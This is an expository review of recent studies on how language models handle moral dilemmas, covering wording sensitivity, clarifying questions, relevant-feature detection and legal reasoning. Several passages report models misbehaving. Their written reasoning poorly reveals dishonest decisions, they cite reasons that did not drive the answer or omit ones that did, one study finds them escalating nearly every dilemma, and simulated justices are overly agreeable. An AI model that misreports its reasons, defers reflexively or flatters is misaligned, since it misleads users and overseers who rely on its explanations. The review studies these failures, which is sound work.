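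They also checked whether the written reasoning reveals what a model will decide. Another model read the reasoning with the decision removed and predicted the answer. It was right about 97% of the time when the answer was honest and about 53% when it was dishonest, hardly better than guessing. Reading a model's explanation is therefore a poor substitute for changing the case and seeing how the model responds.

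The most recent models in these studies do very well when they see two versions of a case side by side. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by having them compare pairs of versions and choose the better option. Each model chose the annotators' answer on at least 238 of the 242 pairs where at least four human annotators agreed. These were the clear pairs, though, and showing two versions together draws attention to whatever differs between them, which doesn't happen when a model judges Victor's case and a variant separately.

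### Both tests on the same cases

In September 2026, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans ran the two tests together in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the role of an automated agent that must either act or hold back. Each of the three scenarios had five levels of seriousness, and each level had five wordings with the same relevant facts and numbers. They ran each of the 25 combinations per scenario 100 times on every model.

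| Scenario | What rises over the five levels | How most models responded |
|---|---|---|
| A monitoring agent finds a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review | The harm, from a contained breach to a poisoned nature reserve and school | They intervened more often, unless they already always did |
| A support agent may recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer | The price, from a trivial fee to half the monthly pension | They recommended it less often |
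| A financial company's agent may answer a question about data policy or only give a link | The sensitivity of the data, from an email address to medical records | They changed little |

Libert and colleagues measure whether a model responds to rising stakes in an orderly way by dividing its net movement by its total movement. Suppose a model intervenes in 20%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 80% of runs as the leak gets worse. Its net movement is 60 points and its total movement is 20 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 80, so it scores 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. The published measure also corrects for random variation. A model that never reverses direction scores 1. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9. But a model that ignores the stakes completely also scores 1, so a high score rules out erratic responses but doesn't show that the model is sensitive to the stakes. The clearest sensitivity was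 in the second scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest.

The results for wording were much worse. For eight of the nine models, changing the wording moved the rate of action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one of the 15 combinations of scenario and level. The largest gap was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. GPT-5.4 reached 97 points. These are the extremes across the 15 combinations, so they don't show how often wording has such a large effect.

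The models' response to stakes can be orderly even though their response to wording is not, because Libert and colleagues average over the five wordings before measuring the response to stakes. A model's average can rise smoothly even when its answers to individual wordings depart from that pattern. Averaging also affects their measure of indecision. They call a model indecisive if its average rate of action is near 50%, and six of the nine models were very indecisive about data policy. But a model that always answers the question in three wordings and never in the other two would average 60% and count as indecisive, even though its response to each wording never varies.

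Libert and colleagues also removed the dilemma from each scenario by rewriting it so that everyone affected and everyone in charge wanted the same thing. In the data policy scenario, two models failed in opposite ways.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed excellent invariance, giving the customer a direct answer almost every time at every level. But it sometimes still did so after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Over all the rewritten versions, some of which favoured answering, it chose correctly about 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 was unstable in the original dilemma but chose correctly in every rewritten version. Someone who ran only the first test would therefore have preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though GPT-5.4 did better on the last.

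Three scenarios are too few to rank models, as Libert and colleagues say. They also conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that developers can align with human values. That seems too strong, since the same models responded sensibly to rising harm and rising prices. A more modest conclusion is that nobody should trust a model's answer to a single wording of a scenario.

Training a model to be consistent doesn't necessarily make it more responsive to the things that matter. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026) describes a model trained on its own moral arguments. On difficult dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before the training and only 6.6% afterwards. But a more important bias, its tendency to side with whichever party told the same story, hardly changed (45.3% before and 44.0% after). The model also accepted the user's framing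 slightly more often after the training (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%).

Too much consistency can be a warning sign. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026) found that the moral explanations of 13 models were almost uniform across dilemmas, far more so than is normal for people. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could score perfectly on their own test by giving the same generic list for every case.

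### Reasoning or answer format?

If the form of a question can change the verdict, it can also change a model's score on a test of reasoning. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues separated form from reasoning in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2 July 2026). They took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, gave a model either the premises or the conclusion, and asked for the missing part. Another model compared the answer with a reference version.

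The score, called F1, combines precision (*P*, the share of the model's statements that match the reference) with recall (*R*, the share of the reference that the model found):

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

Twelve models scored only between 0.39 and 0.51, but when Kierans and colleagues read the reasoning of one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, they found that it was losing points for how its answers were structured. Models often listed several conclusions where the reference had one. If one of four conclusions is right, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.25, so the score is 0.4. A model could also get no credit for splitting "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct statements, because neither matched the whole.

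The researchers therefore changed the instructions and tested five models again. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but choosing the best result afterwards exaggerates the improvement. When every model received the same instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Format explains a good part of the low scores, though GPT-5.1 still scored highest at finding the conclusion.

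Even the higher scores may be weak evidence of reasoning. Removing the passage that contained the argument often raised the scores and otherwise barely lowered them, which suggests that the models had already learned these well-known arguments in training. The grading was also rough, since the model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human grader. A test of Victor's case would need an argument that isn't in the model's training data and grading that accepts a right answer in any reasonable form.

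### Cases with the relevant facts already picked out

Nearly all these experiments share a limitation that Snoswell and colleagues call *moral packaging*. Someone has already selected the facts, so the description contains mostly things that matter. Only one of the 69 evaluations they surveyed gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the moral considerations in it. About a third examined how models weigh relevant features, and some of those did so only indirectly, by changing a scenario and checking whether the verdict changed.

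Packaging makes the sensitivity test in particular easier. If a description has three sentences and one of them now says that Victor has handled thirty transactions, a model can hardly miss the change. Arras's long version of the hospital case is closer to real life, because the cold room and the missing television look like background until someone asks why the patient keeps leaving.

Kilov and colleagues come closer to this by adding a lot of irrelevant detail to their cases. They also tried details that would matter morally in another case but not in this one, and two experts who checked a sample almost always agreed that the additions were irrelevant. But each case is still built on a short story that a model wrote to illustrate one or two moral themes. The real Victor would have a folder of emails, and in one of them the client might mention in passing that the house is security for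 the loan. A model could pass both tests on every packaged version of his case and still overlook that email.

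## Can language models find the alternative interpretations themselves?

The emails in Victor's folder may not mention what the client stands to lose. To handle the case well, a model has to notice that this fact is missing. It can then ask Victor, imagine the possible answers, or write a separate version of the case for each answer. Researchers built systems of all three kinds in 2022 and 2023.

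### Asking for the missing fact

Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, labels a short description of an action as bad, OK or good. It approves of offering someone a cup of coffee without knowing whether that person is a colleague or a toddler. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained another model to ask for such details. Their system works out whether a question is worth asking as follows:

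1. A model writes a question about the situation, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
2. Another model imagines two answers, one that would strengthen the usual judgement (a colleague) and one that would weaken it (a toddler). A filter removes answers that contradict the description or add nothing to it.
3. The system merges each answer into the description.
4. Delphi gives the probability of "bad", "OK" and "good" for each merged description.
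5. The question earns a reward equal to the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Training makes the model more likely to write questions that earn high rewards.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*).

It is 0 if the answers don't change Delphi's probabilities and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all. Here is an example with invented probabilities.

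| Question | Imagined answer | Bad | OK | Good | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A colleague | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| | A toddler | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| When did you offer it? | At breakfast | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| | After dinner | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | |

A good question about Victor's silence over his inexperience would be "What would the client lose if you made a mistake?" The answers "an afternoon" and "a house" should lead to very different judgements. "Could a colleague check your work?" might also score well, because a check makes silence less risky. But Delphi judges one action at a time, so it would judge whether staying silent is acceptable with a check in place, not whether Victor ought to arrange one.

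The reward also doesn't depend on how likely the answers are. "What did you put in the coffee?" would score highly if the system imagined milk and poison as the answers, even though poison is so unlikely that the question is rarely needed.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested ClarifyDelphi's questions on people. Annotators judged each of 500 situations, read a question about it, and said whether they could think of an answer that would support their judgement and one that would reverse it. They could think of both for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37% for a simpler system that always asked "why".

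Another version wrote questions with 14 different openings and kept the question with the largest divergence. Its imagined answers flipped Delphi's verdict more often than ClarifyDelphi's did (33% versus 25%), but annotators could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. Selecting for divergence probably turned up some of Delphi's quirks as well as real gaps in the descriptions. A system that chooses questions this way is limited by the quality of the model that judges the answers.

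Later work suggests that models often don't ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one meaning, from underspecified ones, which are clear but leave out facts needed for the answer. Victor's question is underspecified. The wording of such a request doesn't reveal the gap, so a model can silently assume a value and answer confidently, much as Truth-Teller assumed average stakes. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found this kind of behaviour in three AI research agents, which could respond to a vague query with a well-cited answer to a different question, usually without signalling that anything was missing.

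Evidence is mixed on whether models decline to give moral verdicts. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models allocating kidneys to patients declined to choose far less often than people did. One version of the option to decline read "I need more information". But when *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let six models escalate a decision instead of making it, they escalated between 68% and 100% of a set of dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. For most models, the rate was similar with or without an additional piece of information. Escalating nearly every dilemma is cautious, but it does not identify which fact would settle the matter.

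### Imagining the answers

Sometimes nobody is available to answer. In Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, the model supplies the answers itself. The method is a series of prompts, each of which uses the output of the one before:

1. Pose as many detailed counterfactual questions about the scenario as possible.
2. Answer them, and point out any moral conflict.
3. Summarise whether the person did something wrong, and why.
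4. Choose the best of several such summaries.
5. Use it to answer the original question.

In one scenario, the narrator cut the hair of many of the children last week. The model generated questions about why the narrator did this, whether there was a good reason, and whether the children liked the result. Ma and colleagues call these counterfactual questions, but answering them fills gaps in the description rather than changing its facts.

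The test was Moral Scenarios, part of the widely used MMLU benchmark. Each item describes two actions and asks which, if any, are clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. For example, driving very fast is wrong in the suburbs but not on a racetrack. Each item has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model was Flan-PaLM, a large Google model of the time.

| Method | Accuracy, one final answer | Accuracy, majority of five |
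|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 57.1% | 54.0% |
| Reason step by step | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| Thought experiments | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| Answer directly, after five worked examples | 68.0% | 64.3% |
| Reason step by step, after five worked examples | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| Thought experiments, after five worked examples | 72.7% | 80.5% |

Without worked examples, the thought-experiment method scored 9 points higher than direct answering and 13 points higher than step-by-step reasoning. With worked examples, it beat step-by-step reasoning by at most 1.9 points, and on single answers it scored 2.6 points lower. Part of the gain without examples may come from the extra work, since the method has five stages and generates five responses at each. Ma and colleagues did not compare it with an equally long procedure without counterfactuals.

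The benchmark is a poor guide to dilemmas because its items are supposed to have clear answers. A model does well by settling on the most ordinary reading of each scenario. The fourth step suits the benchmark but would be a mistake in Victor's case. One summary might assume that the client could lose a house, and another that any error would be easy to fix. Choosing between them would mean guessing a fact that Victor could find out. It would be better to keep both summaries and tell him which fact decides between them.

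Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, so they may consider alternative interpretations without a special prompt, though these may not be the right ones.

### Writing whole variants

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a four-stage process for writing the alternatives down and having people judge them. They wanted a collection of cases that could guide AI systems alongside general principles, and they tried the idea on requests for legal advice.

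They first collected 33 "seed" cases, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The company collects and sells users' data and runs advertisements.

Next, 20 legal experts discussed the seed cases in small workshops and named the dimensions that would affect how an AI system should reply. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play its games, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

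GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a case that varied along one dimension. The user sets how many versions, and a higher number gives finer steps. When asked for three versions about the advertisers, GPT-4 wrote one in which they collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company.

Feng and colleagues plan a last stage in which members of the public would rate five kinds of reply to each version, including a refusal, a detailed answer and a follow-up question. Participants could also edit the case or ask the model for a different variation. Feng and colleagues report no ratings.

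The dimensions resemble HYPO's but have no directions or decided cases attached. Each is a short phrase, and the language model generates its possible values. Experts can therefore add one quickly, whereas Ashley had to build each of his by hand. Nobody has to fix a direction in advance, which would help with a case like Rick's, where people disagree about whether his mother's suspicions favour telling her. But GPT-4 rewrites the whole text, while HYPO changes only one entry.

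Lawyers might apply the method to Victor's case by naming three missing facts, such as the client's possible loss, the client's own legal knowledge and the availability of expert help. A model could write three versions of the case for each fact, and people could judge whether Victor should speak up in each of the nine. Their judgments would show which of the missing facts they think matter, but not how the facts interact, because each version would vary only one.

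*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), a later paper by two members of the team, tested how well past cases guide decisions. A language model moderated Reddit comments and rated how toxic posts were by retrieving similar past cases, picking out the ones that applied, and basing its decision on them. Its decisions were compared with those made by members of a particular group. In four of the five groups, using past cases was 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more accurate than giving the model written rules. The result supports guiding AI with cases, but the precedents were decisions about real comments and posts, so the experiment did not test whether invented variants would work as well.

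### Noticing what matters

All three methods require a person or system to recognise which facts are relevant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the group behind the 2026 test of moral sensitivity, compared this skill in people and models. For each case, the researchers asked six models to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each mattered, reach a judgement, and identify further information that might be relevant. Members of the public answered the same questions. Almost 1,200 other people then read pairs of answers and chose the better one for each of the five tasks.

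The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. The second used 12 new cases. The researchers had removed morally loaded language from these and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail.

| Compared with the public's answers | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better at finding relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 | None |
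| Significantly worse at finding relevant features | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Better at naming missing information | GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The differences are smaller than they look in the table. GPT-4o's lead on the published cases means readers would prefer its list of features to the human one about 58% of the time, and Claude's deficit on the new cases means they would prefer its list about 41% of the time. The human answers were also better than average, because Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of several for each case.

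They conclude that ready-made cases make models look more competent than they are. That is plausible, but the new cases' moral content was also harder to identify, and the models could not have seen these cases in training, so either difference could explain the drop in performance. Surprisingly, readers rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than the public's. The philosophers may have had no special skill at the task, or the readers, who were not philosophers, may have been unable to recognise it.

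These models are now old, and the questions helped them a good deal. A model that can name missing information when asked may still give Victor a confident answer if nobody asks what is missing.

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) came closer to testing what models notice on their own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios, and 39% of the criteria concern identifying relevant considerations and underlying assumptions. The models received each scenario without the criteria, and another model then checked their reasoning against the list.

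| Model | Criteria for identifying considerations met |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% |

The 14 models in the results table average 52.7%, though the paper's text gives a lower figure. In one case about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

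When experts wrote 500-word analyses of 30 cases, their best efforts had average overall scores of only 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Few people would think of everything on a list of 20 or more criteria that two experts had worked on, so the models' scores don't show that they miss half of what a good human reasoner would see. The ranking of the models is also doubtful. For OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's commercial models, the researchers generally had only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit considerations that the model did raise. The two highest scores in the table belong to open models, whose full reasoning was available.

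Law offers a more direct test of whether models can produce hypotheticals. Supreme Court justices' questions inspired HYPO, and *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) had models play the justices. The models received the facts of a case and part of the real argument, and had to produce a particular justice's next question. People comparing the results often found the models' questions at least as realistic as the real ones.

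To see what the questions covered, the researchers ran nine simulated justices three times each on a lawyer's opening statement. Five of the eight systems touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the actual argument, but even the best system addressed every part of an issue only 41% of the time. The models posed some hypotheticals, but their questions were less varied than the real justices' and mostly fell into one or two types.

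The simulated justices were also too agreeable. When a lawyer suddenly conceded the case and began arguing for the other side, they objected less than 10% of the time. A model this agreeable may also fail to question a user's assumptions. If Victor remarks that the client has probably guessed, the model may accept this and base its advice on it.

### Variants that change more than intended

Feng and colleagues' own examples show how easily a rewritten case can change more than intended. GPT-4 was supposed to vary only what the advertisers do. But the owner of the game company originally asked, "What should our legal strategy include, consider, or be?", and all three of GPT-4's versions replace this with a question about privacy rules, advertising rules and users' consent. The new question names the legal issues that matter, so a model that would have overlooked consent in the original might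 mention it in every variant.

The same could happen with Victor. A model asked for a version in which the client could lose a house might also add that the client is elderly and has nobody else to turn to. If the advice then changes, the possible loss of the house may not be the reason.

Strict instructions reduce the risk. To add irrelevant details to posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the model to insert exactly one neutral sentence of no more than 20 tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words) and not to alter relationships, intentions or outcomes. But instructions don't guarantee the result, as the deleted sentence about a narrator's height and weight shows.

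A better safeguard is to check the finished text. For *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) needed thousands of short passages, each expressing only one of CATO's 26 factors and any others it implied. One model wrote the passages, a second checked each against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. A person who checked 220 passages without seeing the labels agreed with them on 217.

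Even so, some unintended factors may have slipped through. One published example is meant to contain only one factor, that a company took no security measures. The company's secret is its supplier network. In a second version, the secret becomes a chemical formula, and Zhang and Ashley present this as a change in the type of information. But CATO treats information about customers and suppliers as a factor favouring the defendant, so the change seems to remove a factor that the first version was not supposed to contain.

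Ethics has no agreed list of 26 factors to check against. For Victor's case, a second model could list every difference between the two versions without being told which difference was intended, but a person would still have to decide which differences belong. A program that rejected every additional change would also reject correct variants, because if Victor has handled thirty transactions, the client's right to hear about his inexperience should disappear.

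### Lists that never reach the verdict

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) found that language models can list the differences between legal cases much more easily than they can work out which ones matter. A model could similarly tell Victor that the client may already know, that a house may be at stake and that a colleague might help, and then advise him to speak up without using any of these possibilities.

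They generated pairs of trade secrets cases, each a list of four CATO factors, and gave the models three tasks. The easiest was to list the distinctions, meaning differences that make a precedent a poor guide to the current case. For example, if the company in the precedent had security measures and won, while the company in the current case has none, that difference is a distinction.

The next task was to work out how each side could argue about a given distinction. The company might downplay the distinction by pointing out that its competitor signed a nondisclosure agreement, which also shows an effort to protect the secret. If the company has no such evidence, its opponent can emphasise the distinction.

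The hardest task was to find every *significant* distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and the other side cannot play down. The models had a diagram of how the factors relate to broader legal concerns. A program worked out the correct answers from fixed rules.

| Task | Accuracy of the five reasoning models |
|---|---|
| List the distinctions | 100% for every model |
| Say whether a distinction can be emphasised or played down | 64.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 92.1% (GPT-5) |
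| Find all the significant distinctions | 11.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 34.0% (Qwen3) |

Part of the collapse comes from the scoring, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Qwen3 got 78.7% on the second task. At that accuracy, it would get every distinction right in a pair with four about 0.787⁴ = 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 0.921⁴ = 72%, far above any model's score, so GPT-5 must have had further difficulty putting the steps together. More thinking did not reliably help. On the second task, GPT-5 wrote 45% more on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right, perhaps because those questions were harder.

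These are artificial problems with precise rules, and a model might do better or worse with a story. *MoReBench* found a similar but weaker pattern. On average, the models met 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 47.9% of those for integrating them logically. Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning met only 32.3% of the criteria for helping someone to act. In one example, the model reasoned only that it should give a balanced analysis covering several ethical frameworks and practical solutions.

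A model that lists possible assumptions but doesn't use them in its advice is not always at fault, since the right advice may be the same under every assumption. Researchers can check by giving the model each assumption as a fact, in separate conversations, and comparing the advice.

### Reasons that did not drive the answer

A model can also cite the interpretations it listed to explain its verdict and still have reached that verdict some other way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* uses the term "moral ventriloquism" for fluent moral language that may have little to do with how a model reached its answer. Readers cannot easily detect this, so researchers remove the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes.

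*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) names two ways a model can misreport what influenced its answer. An *omission* leaves out information that influenced the answer, and a *false attribution* cites information that had no influence. Suppose a model tells Victor to speak up because the client could lose a house. If it gives the same advice when no house is at stake, citing the house may be a false attribution. The model makes an omission if Victor's fee affects the advice but it never mentions the fee.

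Models can be poor at predicting such effects. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B several documents bearing on a yes-or-no question and asked which one's removal would most change its decision. When the researchers removed the documents one at a time, they found that the model had named the right one for only 26% of 200 questions. The study tested one fairly old model, and the questions were not moral ones, but Victor would want to know something similar: which fact his advice depends on most.

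Legal citations raise a similar problem. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested models on court cases and contracts, and warns that a model's citing an authority is not enough to show that it reasoned from that authority. Training may help, since *Did the Model Use That?* reports that models trained on counterfactuals get better at identifying what they relied on.

It is hard to say how often models misreport their reasons, because estimates depend on the grading method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which something was known to have influenced a model's answer. A keyword search found that the model's reasoning acknowledged the influence in 74.4% of cases. Adding language models as judges raised the figure to 82.6%. A stricter judge, which required the influence to play a real part in the stated reasoning, put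 it at 69.7%. For one model, the last two methods differed by more than 30 percentage points.

Removing reasons one at a time can also make a correct attribution look false, since another reason may be enough to produce the same advice.
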